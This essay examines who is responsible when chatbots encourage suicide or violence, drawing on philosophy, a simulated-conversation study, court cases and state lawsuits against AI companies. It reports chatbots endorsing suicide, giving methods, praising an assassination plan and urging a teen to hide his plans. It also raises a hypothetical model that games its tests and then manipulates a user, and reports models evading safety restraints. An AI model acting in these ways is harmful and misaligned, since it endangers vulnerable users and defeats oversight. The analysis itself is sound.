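Suppose a woman asks three friends whether she should leave her job to open a bakery. All three encourage her, and the bakery fails. The decision was still hers, because she knew roughly what she was risking and could have ignored them. People are responsible for their free and informed choices. Because adults answer for their own choices, they can also expect others to let them choose.

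Several things can make a choice less free or less informed. A 14-year-old may not grasp how much his feelings will change within months. Depression can make a bad month seem permanent. A delusion may leave someone able to act but mistaken about what he is doing, as Chail was when he expected to be united with Sarai. Isolation removes people who might have corrected the user. Dependence makes it harder to disagree with the chatbot, because a user with no other confidant has a lot to lose by falling out with it.

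All of these come in degrees, so a user can keep part of the responsibility. Chail was psychotic, but the judge still found his responsibility significant. The cause of the user's condition also matters. A barman who serves a man who arrived drunk does wrong, but he is less to blame than one who spent the evening getting the man drunk. A company is likewise more to blame if months with its chatbot cut a boy off from his family than if he was already alone. The user may also have contributed to the reply. An adult who rewords a request five times to get past a refusal bears more responsibility for the reply than someone who never asked for it.

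Saying that a person's suicide was their own choice doesn't mean blaming them for it. We can ask how much of the decision was Adam Raine's without thinking he did anything wrong.

### Who made the companion?

Users help shape a chatbot's replies, so someone who built a companion to agree with him might seem to have little reason to complain when it does.

A case in Raicu's *Chatbots and Agency* shows why this doesn't always follow. A man had spent several months with a companion chatbot whose personality and interests he had selected. As an experiment, he told it he was thinking of suicide. It supported the idea and, when he asked, gave him guidance on methods. He then tried another companion from the same company with the default settings, and it suggested methods too. After he switched on a feature that let the companion write first, he found two messages the next day supporting his plan.

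His choices can't explain what the default companion wrote. One man's screenshots don't show how often this happens, but his comparison is a good way to separate a user's influence from a company's. If the default version gives the same encouragement, the company can't easily blame the user's settings.

### Delusions that a user and a chatbot build together

Chail's influence on Sarai is harder to separate from Sarai's influence on him. Osler (2025) argues in *Hallucinating with AI* that a delusion can extend across a person and a chatbot. She starts from an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as other people remember it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of his memory.

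Osler thinks that tools can be part of someone's thinking to varying degrees. A notebook that a person trusts and uses constantly is more a part of it than a map they borrow for a weekend. People can also think together, as when a couple piece together their memories of an old holiday, each supplying details the other has forgotten. If both remember a detail wrongly, they may end up more certain of it than either was before.

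On this account, Sarai worked like both the notebook and the spouse. Chail used the app to develop his plan, and it also gave him what looked like another person's approval. Sarai called the plan "very wise" and said it was impressed that he was an assassin. People often rely on each other to check what is real, as when someone who hears a strange ringing asks her partner whether he hears it too. Sarai could agree with what Chail believed but had no way to check whether it was true.

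A joint delusion doesn't imply joint responsibility. Otto's notebook may be part of his memory, but we don't hold the notebook responsible for a wrong address. Osler says that her account doesn't attribute human psychological abilities to the AI. Her account does affect how responsibility divides between the user and the company. Chail had less chance to correct his beliefs if he mainly checked them with a chatbot that kept confirming them, and the company had designed that chatbot.

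Still, Chail formed his plan months before he met Sarai, so at most he and Sarai sustained and developed it. Osler also doubts that better engineering could fully solve the problem. According to ScienceBlog's *When Chatbots Join the Delusion*, she points out that chatbots depend on what users tell them about their lives, and that a chatbot that challenged every claim would be unusable. A company can't reasonably promise that its chatbot will never go along with a false belief, but it can try to prevent the chatbot from telling a self-described assassin that he is well trained.

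### An adult's role-play and a child's

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to play a cult leader who urges her heroine to walk into the sea. Because she asked for the words, knows they are fiction and can stop whenever she likes, she has little cause to blame the company if they upset her. A company that refused her request would be treating her like a child.

Suppose a lonely 14-year-old receives the same words from a companion he has talked to every night for months. Like Setzer, he may no longer be pretending. Voinea and colleagues call chatbots "leaky" fiction because companies design them in ways that weaken the boundary with real life. A companion may write that it missed the user after a day without messages, and its messages arrive in a window that looks like the one he uses to message his friends. Character.AI displays a notice that everything its characters say is made up. The notice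 is useful, but the woman who set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend Leo knew he wasn't real and still said he had real effects on her life.

A chatbot company can't always tell whether a request comes from a novelist or a boy, since both may type the same words. Bars have the same difficulty with young-looking customers, so they ask for identification. A company that offers intense role-play to anyone who clicks a button has chosen not to check users' ages.

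### What a company can foresee and control

Voinea and colleagues compare chatbots with two older kinds of fiction:

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Complete before publication, very little afterwards | Sets the rules and can update them | Less control over content, but continuing control over the product |
| Fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed | Changes with each user |
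| Audience's part | Reads and interprets | Acts within the rules | Helps to create the story |
| Experience | Separate sessions with natural stopping points | Varies from game to game | Can continue at any hour |

From left to right, creators have less say over the story each person experiences. Voinea and colleagues deny that this makes creators less responsible for what the story leads to. They hold that someone is responsible for a harm their actions or creations contribute to if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk.

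Goethe could not watch his readers or change the copies they had bought, so he had to take any precautions before publication. Riot Games, which makes the online game League of Legends, can detect patterns of abusive play and intervene. An AI company can do much more, because it can monitor individual conversations and change the product for everyone. When Replika's companions sexually harassed users, the company reduced their capacity for erotic role-play.

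A company can therefore be responsible for what its chatbot says without being able to predict the particular sentence. A pool manager knows that some children will run on wet tiles, even though she can't predict which child will slip. Likewise, a company can expect that some users will be suicidal, that some will become attached to a companion chatbot, and that a model trained to please people will sometimes agree with them when it shouldn't.

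Under this test, a company can't excuse itself by choosing not to look at its users' conversations, because the standard is what a prudent company could have foreseen. The doctor who skipped the chart to play golf had no excuse for the same reason. Privacy is a more serious difficulty than deliberate ignorance. People confide in chatbots partly because they think no one is listening, and some would stop if they knew that an employee might read their messages. So a company is not always wrong to monitor conversations less closely than it could.

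### Evidence from simulated conversations

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) examined how predictable these failures are. They collected 18 reported cases of serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, and varied the user's age, sex, income and circumstances to produce 2,160 scenarios. They used GPT-5 to write the users' messages, which progressed from early signs to an acute crisis, and sent the same messages to four models. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then judged whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or did neither.

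Overall, 37% of the replies made things worse. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Replies that helped, average over the six conditions | Replies that made things worse at the first stage | Replies that made things worse at the last stage of the homicide scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7% | 20.8% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.2% | 50.9% | 47.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% |
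| Euryale, a model for role-play | 25.8% | 54.9% | 86.5% |

These results are relevant to both parts of the test. University researchers found the failures without access to any company's private logs, so a company with millions of conversations could find them too. GPT-5 responded far better than Euryale to the same messages, so many of the bad replies were avoidable.

The user's age, sex and income accounted for 3.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the model, the condition and the stage of the crisis together accounted for 96.1%. These must be shares of only the variation that the analysis could explain, because the same model gave both good and bad replies within a single condition. The larger figure also includes the condition and the stage of the crisis, which companies don't choose, so it doesn't measure companies' share of the responsibility.

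The percentages are also rough because replies that failed to notice a user was deteriorating counted as making things worse, so many of the replies counted this way were not encouragement. GPT-5-mini had access to the harmful outcome behind each scenario, which may have made it stricter, and it was also judging a model from its own company. The simulated users followed a fixed script, so a good reply could never calm them down. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions that companies add to their products.

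What a company could foresee also depends on the date. The study relies on harms that had already become public, so we can learn little from it about what Replika's makers should have expected in December 2021. By 2023, the press had reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after a chatbot called Eliza encouraged him. By the time Setzer died in 2024 and Raine in 2025, the companies could no longer treat this kind of harm as a surprise.

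### Three difficulties for the test

Some harms from a chatbot's replies are unforeseeable. Suppose a chatbot quotes a cheerful song lyric to a grieving man, who had used the same line as a private signal with his dead brother. If he takes it as a call to join his brother, no prudent company could have expected it. Voinea and colleagues accept that companies aren't responsible for harms like this. But a reply that helps a suicidal boy hide his plans is different, because a company can foresee that kind of reply even if it can't predict the exact words.

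Openly released models, such as Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, raise a different problem because anyone can download them, change them and run them on their own computers. The original developer then can't monitor the conversations or withdraw the model, so two of the main reasons for holding AI companies more responsible than novelists no longer apply. The developer still has a duty to test the model before release. It also chose to give up control, so it can't excuse itself later by saying that it didn't know how people were using the model.

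Some of the responsibility moves to the people who adapt an open model and to the firm that puts it in an app. Members of the public tuned Euryale for role-play and companionship, and it did worst of the four models. But the study didn't include the model they started from, so we can't tell how much of the problem their changes caused.

A companion chatbot that harms one user may help many others, for example by supporting someone through a divorce. Voinea and colleagues don't expect companies to eliminate every risk. They suggest weighing the remaining risk against the benefits and the safer alternatives, and withdrawing a chatbot if it keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it.

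Benefits to others can justify offering a product, but they don't cancel what the company owes to someone it harms. A vaccination programme may be right to go ahead even though it will injure a few people, but it should still compensate them. Benefits also don't excuse a harm that the company could have prevented without losing them. A chatbot can help people through a divorce, for example, without advising a suicidal teenager to hide his plans from his parents.

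### The warnings inside OpenAI

Sometimes a company knows about a particular user. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had been describing gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. Some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, as The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

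According to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting that she had opened a second ChatGPT account. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

Lawsuits filed in September make the more serious allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision.

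Even without the disputed part, the reported debate shows that some people at OpenAI foresaw possible violence by this user. It doesn't show that the decision was unreasonable, since many people write about violence and never hurt anyone, and every false alarm could send armed police to an innocent person's home. But OpenAI's standard for reporting required a "credible and imminent" risk of serious physical harm, and the shooting came eight months after the warning. A threat can be credible long before it is imminent, when there is most time to help.

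OpenAI also had more control than its decision suggests. After the shooting, it said it would tighten its safety measures and had set up a direct channel to the police, according to the German broadcaster DW. None of this depends on whether ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar. A company that learns of a threat may have a duty to protect the people in danger even if its chatbot said nothing wrong.

### Could it be that nobody is responsible?

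In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn could cause harms for which nobody is responsible. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarises his argument in two steps:

1. A machine that people have programmed doesn't seem to be a moral agent, so it can't bear the blame for what it does.
2. If it learns so well that its programmers can't foresee what it will do, they can't bear the blame either.

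Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon bombs surrendering soldiers, it may seem unfair to blame the programmer, who couldn't predict this, or the officer, who didn't order it. Blaming the weapon seems pointless because nothing we did to it would count as punishment.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* distinguishes a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves the blame, from a gap in accountability, where nobody can explain what the system did. The parents of a dead child might face a gap in accountability but not in culpability, since a company could be plainly negligent and still be unable to say why its chatbot sent one message and not another.

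Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents his reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and it isn't fitting to hold the machine responsible either, then nobody ought to be held responsible, and there is no gap, just as there is none after a landslide.

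Comparing the harm a chatbot causes to a landslide is less convincing when a company profits from the chatbot. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects that correcting a faulty system afterwards does nothing to stop developers from releasing unsafe products. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer allow for this worry by defining a responsibility gap to include cases where the people involved are partly responsible, but less so than the harm seems to call for. They still think that ordinary ideas of responsibility can cope with new technology better than Matthias feared.

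Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that there are usually too many responsible people, not too few. One of his examples is very close to encouragement. Amazon's Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Kiener argues that a person must answer for a harm if two conditions hold:

1. The person caused the harm.
2. The person had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

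Neither condition requires fault. He adapts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be appalling for him to shrug and drive on. The parents are entitled to hear from him what happened and what care he took. Similarly, the engineers, testers and managers behind an AI system may all owe an explanation even if none of them was careless.

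This is a helpful account of what families can demand, but it depends on causation. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death, Kiener's conditions don't require anyone at OpenAI to answer for it. But his parents would surely still be entitled to an explanation of the messages. A better account would also require people to answer for exposing someone to a danger they had a duty to guard against.

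When many people share responsibility for a chatbot, it can be hard to find one who did something seriously wrong. One team trains the model, another writes the chatbot's personality, a third decides when to interrupt a conversation, and an executive sets the release date. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap comes down to this older "problem of many hands", unless we turn from individuals to collective agents. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein think language models make the problem worse, and recommend examining how organisations and the individuals within them interact. *Find the Gap* adds that people inside such organisations are often cut off from those they may harm.

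The second step of Matthias's argument is now the weaker one when applied to encouragement. Developers can foresee that some replies will encourage people in crisis to do harmful things, even if they can't foresee everything a chatbot will write. They are responsible for any failure to take reasonable precautions. If a harmful reply gets through despite every reasonable precaution, there may be nobody to blame, but the company still has to explain what happened and try to put it right.

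### Would blaming the chatbot let the company off?

When the man in Raicu's example complained, the company behind the companions told him it didn't want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". This makes a decision about the company's own product sound like respect for someone else's opinions. A piece on AIhub warns that people can use this kind of language to deflect responsibility, by describing a system's ability to work independently as moral agency.

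Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, similarly worries that if the law treated machines as responsible, someone could use a self-driving car to kill a spouse and then blame the car. Balogh also responds to the philosopher John Sullins, who had compared robots to guide dogs, which people praise along with their trainers. Balogh replies that a dog has a nature of its own before anyone trains it, whereas people design everything about a machine. This contrast, like Courtenage's argument about designers, is weaker for language models, but the worry about people blaming machines doesn't depend on it.

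Blaming a chatbot would reduce the blame people deserve only if responsibility were a fixed sum, and it generally isn't. A court sentenced James Perry to death, later changed to life imprisonment, for three murders he had been hired to commit. The man who hired him also received a life sentence. Neither was less guilty because the other was involved. If a chatbot could deserve blame for encouraging a suicide, the company that released it could deserve just as much blame as if the chatbot deserved none.

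Compensation is different because the amount is fixed. If a family is owed a million dollars, every dollar one party pays reduces what the others owe. Public attention is limited too, and a newspaper that fills its front page with a chatbot's wrongdoing has less room to cover the people who approved the chatbot.

A chatbot's agency could also reduce the company's blame by limiting what the company could know. Suppose a model behaved perfectly in every test because it had worked out what the testers wanted, then manipulated a user for its own purposes. The company might resemble an employer deceived by a clever employee. But it would need to show that its tests were good enough to justify this excuse, and it could hardly use the excuse if the chatbot had been openly agreeing with desperate people for months.

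Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself. It treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that comes about through someone else's free choice, and it says that a person who gives Claude false information to get its help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, tells them not to encourage self-harm, but also not to act as enforcers of law or morality.

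These documents assign duties to the models, but the companies that write them keep their own duties. Parents who tell a six-year-old that she is responsible for the hamster are still responsible if it starves. If anything, the documents make it harder for a company to plead ignorance, since a company that tells its model not to encourage self-harm has evidently thought of the possibility.

### One case, party by party

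Suppose that the Raines' account is accurate and that the messages contributed to Adam's death. OpenAI disputes this, and no court has decided it. On that assumption, the three senses of responsibility give different results for the people and things involved:

| | Does the conduct express who they are? | Can others ask them for their reasons? | Is blame fitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Only in part, given his age and depression | He might have explained, if someone had known to ask | No |
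| ChatGPT | Unclear, because it is unclear what the messages would belong to | It can write reasons, but they may not be why it wrote the messages | Nobody has shown that it is |
| OpenAI | Yes, for its choices about design, testing and release | Yes | Yes, if it could have foreseen and reasonably prevented such messages |
| Individual staff | Depends on what each person decided | Yes, about their own part | Only if they knew or should have known of the danger and could have acted |

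Adam made a choice, but he was 16 and wrote that he wanted his parents to notice and stop him. That wish is a good reason not to treat the choice as settled or wholly his own. His parents could not respond to what they didn't know, and ChatGPT had advised him to hide it from them.

ChatGPT produced the messages, so on this assumption it was one of the causes of his death. If future evidence showed that it understood the danger and could have put his safety first, but sought his approval instead, it might deserve blame as well. OpenAI would be no less to blame, because it would still have given a vulnerable boy a confidant that put his approval ahead of his safety.

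OpenAI's share of the responsibility comes from offering a product that could talk to a teenager about suicide for months and end up helping him conceal it, whether or not anyone there wanted that. The company points out that ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times, which is evidence that it had taken some precautions. But a teacher who had told a pupil a hundred times to see a counsellor could not claim that she had no idea he was in danger. The referrals suggest that the system could detect the risk, so OpenAI needs to explain why this didn't lead to anything more effective, such as ending the conversation or involving an adult.

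Responsibility would divide differently if the facts were different. If Adam had been a healthy 40-year-old novelist who invented the whole conversation for a book, OpenAI would bear little responsibility. If he had been suicidal but had disguised every message as fiction, the company would have a better excuse, though not a complete one if the disguise was obvious. If an engineer had warned that safeguards weakened in long conversations and a manager had released the product anyway, the manager would deserve much more blame than the engineer.

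## How courts and lawmakers have assigned responsibility

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

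In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives told people, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages. The tribunal didn't need to consider whether a chatbot can be morally responsible, because the airline owed its customers accurate information however it delivered it.

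In an American case about an AI shopping tool, judges attributed the tool's actions to its user instead of the company. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser that can shop on Amazon for its users, and Amazon accused the company of breaking anti-hacking law. In August 2026 a federal appeals court thought this claim unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the court as finding that the AI tool hadn't accessed them either. This ruling is compatible with the one in Moffatt's case, since Moffatt relied on a chatbot while Perplexity's users directed an AI tool. A user in crisis both relies on a chatbot and directs it, so neither ruling settles who is liable for what it encourages him to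 do.

### Why accomplice liability fits badly

A criminal conviction usually requires a wrongful act and a guilty mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that American law generally treats people as accomplices only if they help or encourage a crime with the purpose of seeing it succeed, not if they merely know about it. In a 1967 California case, a man named Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court held that he had not joined in their crimes because he charged them the usual rate and gave them no special help.

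With a human accomplice, the person who gives the help or encouragement also has the guilty mind. ChatGPT produced the messages that Phoenix Ikner read, but no court recognises it as a defendant with purposes. OpenAI's employees have purposes, but none of them wrote the messages, and nobody has shown that any of them wanted a shooting. Suicide isn't a crime, so helping someone do it doesn't make a person an accomplice, but some states make that help a separate offence. In California it is a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and the requirement that the person act deliberately raises the same problem about purpose.

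Prosecutors can sometimes infer a company's purpose from how it does business. Just Security compares the cases against the classified ads website Backpage and the delivery firm FedEx. The last column applies the same tests to a chatbot.

| | Backpage | FedEx | A general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific was the help? | Staff edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past moderators | It allegedly delivered drugs for illegal online pharmacies | Replies can fit one user's plan, but no employee writes them |
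| Did criminals get special treatment? | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Did the company shape its business around the crime? | Yes | No | No |

Two Backpage officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. The government dropped its case against FedEx four days into the trial. A chatbot can look worse than Backpage on the first test because it tailors its help to each user, but the tailoring is evidence of purpose only if somebody intended it.

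Crimes of recklessness may suit these cases better, since they don't require anyone to want the harm. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after she ignored repeated warnings about her two huge dogs and walked them unmuzzled through her apartment building, where they killed a neighbour. Companies have fared better. Jurors acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fatal fire in one of its Pinto cars, and when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company. A case against an AI company would probably depend on what its managers knew, so warnings like those that OpenAI's staff reportedly gave about Jesse Van Rootselaar would matter a great deal.

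English law comes closer to punishing encouragement as such. The Suicide Act 1961 makes it a crime to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a suicide, with that intention, and the Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar offence for serious self-harm. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone was hurt, so they could avoid the dispute about causation that divides OpenAI and the Raines, but they would still have to prove intention. For other crimes, the Serious Crime Act 2007 can make people guilty even without intending to encourage them, if they believe that the crime will happen and that their act will encourage or assist it. Lauria might therefore have been guilty under English law. But all these offences apply to a "person", which can mean a company but not a chatbot.

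### What the judge decided in the Character.AI case

Megan Garcia sued for damages, so she didn't have to prove a crime. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, asked the court to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. It cited earlier suits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons, Courthouse News reported. Garcia answered that speech requires a person as the speaker. She relied on a ruling about a talking cat named Blackie, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

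Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". This left open whether chatbots have free-speech protection, though many people took it to mean that they have none. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. Most of Garcia's claims could therefore go ahead, including some against Google, which had close ties to the company.

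Judge Conway wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that nobody had argued otherwise. He also finds it absurd to doubt that words strung together are speech. He thinks the judge could have asked whose speech it was, and that the company had confused matters by avoiding that question.

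No appeals court reviewed the ruling. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and others. The settlements leave open whether the chatbot's words were speech and whether the app was defective.

### The free-speech defence and Edelson's answer

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh, with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, argues that the First Amendment could protect a chatbot's words even if chatbots have no rights. They appeal partly to the rights of the company that made the chatbot, but mainly to its users' rights to listen and to use software to express themselves. Similarly, a government that banned a dead novelist's books would wrong her readers, even though she has no rights to assert.

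Damages can restrict speech as effectively as a ban. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites the Supreme Court's reasoning that fear of ruinous damages makes people censor themselves. A company with that fear might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide at all, even with a widow trying to understand her husband's death.

If chatbots' words have the same protection as human speech, some encouragement may be lawful. Americans may advocate crime in general terms unless they intend to cause imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. Courts disagree about whether the law protects encouraging suicide. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, urged strangers online to kill themselves. In his case, the state's Supreme Court in 2014 struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it. The Massachusetts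 court rejected Michelle Carter's free-speech defence because it found her words integral to a crime.

Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, prefers to treat what ChatGPT did as conduct, and compares it with coercion. That comparison would help him if ChatGPT had threatened Adam, since the First Amendment doesn't protect real threats, but the quoted messages contain no threats. His firm's complaint offers a better answer. It describes Adam's death as "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). On this view, a jury could find the company liable for how it built the product without punishing anyone for an idea.

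Goldman thinks the distinction between design and content is illusory, because nobody can describe the app's defects without discussing what it does. He is right about some defects, such as flattery, which is a matter of what the chatbot says. But a company could end a conversation after repeated suicidal messages, or check a user's age, without taking a side on any idea. Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for failing to check ages, because the government can't require such checks online. That argument became weaker a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages.

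### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

*Raine v. OpenAI* is now one of the coordinated cases before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. The number of cases grew from 13 in January 2026 to 33 by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). MLex reported that Microsoft is also a defendant in the coordinated litigation. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

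Besides denying that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, OpenAI has blamed his misuse of it, noting that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. In the coordinated cases, it also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Strict product liability can make a company pay for harm from a defect even if the company was careful. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would probably have to prove carelessness. Neither defence requires OpenAI to claim that ChatGPT was responsible for its own messages.

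One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of his mother's estate and Soelberg's own estate are both suing OpenAI, and a court has let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Such claims don't have to present the killer as blameless, because American juries can often divide fault by percentages among the people and companies involved. A chatbot can't be assigned a share because it isn't a legal person.

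A woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting is also suing OpenAI in federal court. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She has answered that the First Amendment does not shield it from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. What OpenAI could have known matters in these arguments the way ChatGPT's own understanding would matter in a moral argument about the chatbot.

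### Florida's attempts to hold OpenAI to account

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, began a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. In late September, Rohrer (2026) still described criminal charges only as a possibility in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. Uthmeier's civil suit, filed on 1 June, accuses the company of negligence, misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that a federal judge had returned the suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to state court in September.

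On 28 September, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Much of the request has little to do with encouragement. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that it cites incidents in which OpenAI's models got around safety restraints while doing tasks, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI responded that it wanted to work with states on rules for the entire industry, not just one company.

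Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. Because a false advertising claim concerns the company's own statements, the states can pursue the main charge without establishing whose speech a chatbot's output is or what the chatbot intended, which are two of the hardest issues in the families' cases.

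Uthmeier has also proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products "aid or abet crimes" (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) describes the penalties as applying when chatbots "engage in crimes". That wording treats the chatbot as the offender and the company as the one to punish. Allowing a company to be found guilty when nobody there had a guilty mind would be a large change. A law limited to companies that knowingly ignored a danger would be much closer to ordinary recklessness.

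### Laws about autonomy and personhood

California has barred the defense that Air Canada seemed to offer. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, people and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. OpenAI may therefore argue that ChatGPT didn't cause a death, but not that the company isn't liable because ChatGPT acted autonomously. Another California law, Senate Bill 243, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to meet several duties, including having a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and lets people injured by a violation sue.

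Other states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems, the status that allows a person or company to own property, sue and be sued. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects, and Utah followed in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient. Legislators can decide whether a chatbot may own property, but whether it can feel doesn't depend on their vote.

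There are good practical reasons to deny chatbots personhood. If a family had to sue a chatbot that owned nothing instead of its maker, the maker would avoid liability and the family would win a judgment that nobody had to pay. These reasons don't depend on whether the chatbot understands what it writes.

### Prosecuting the equivalent of a guilty mind

Laura Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist in California, thinks regulation alone is too weak. She accepts that existing criminal law doesn't cover chatbots, because they can't form a blameworthy desire. In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Sheppard (2026) suggests basing prosecutions on the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind instead. A chatbot would meet this standard if it had full knowledge of a highly foreseeable crime and still produced replies that unequivocally helped.

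Lauria, though, also knew about a crime and helped, and the court let him go because he lacked the purpose of furthering it. Sheppard discusses his case, but her standard would be harsher on software than on him. The standard could also require an equivalent of purpose, perhaps by borrowing the test from Ward and colleagues. Prosecutors would then have to show that the chatbot would have replied differently if the crime were certain to happen anyway. A chatbot that helped everyone with everything would have given the same reply, so it would be innocent under this test, however dangerous it was.

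An equivalent of recklessness would be more useful. Sheppard notes that the American rule on murders during other felonies can apply to accomplices who show "reckless indifference to human life", and thinks this describes ChatGPT well. The rule doesn't apply here, because it presupposes guilt of the underlying felony, but legislators could write a new offence. They would then have to specify what a chatbot knows. Most of the models Peart and colleagues tested responded much better to warning signs in one message than to the same signs spread over a conversation. If liability depended on a chatbot's knowledge, a company might prefer a chatbot that detected fewer warning signs.

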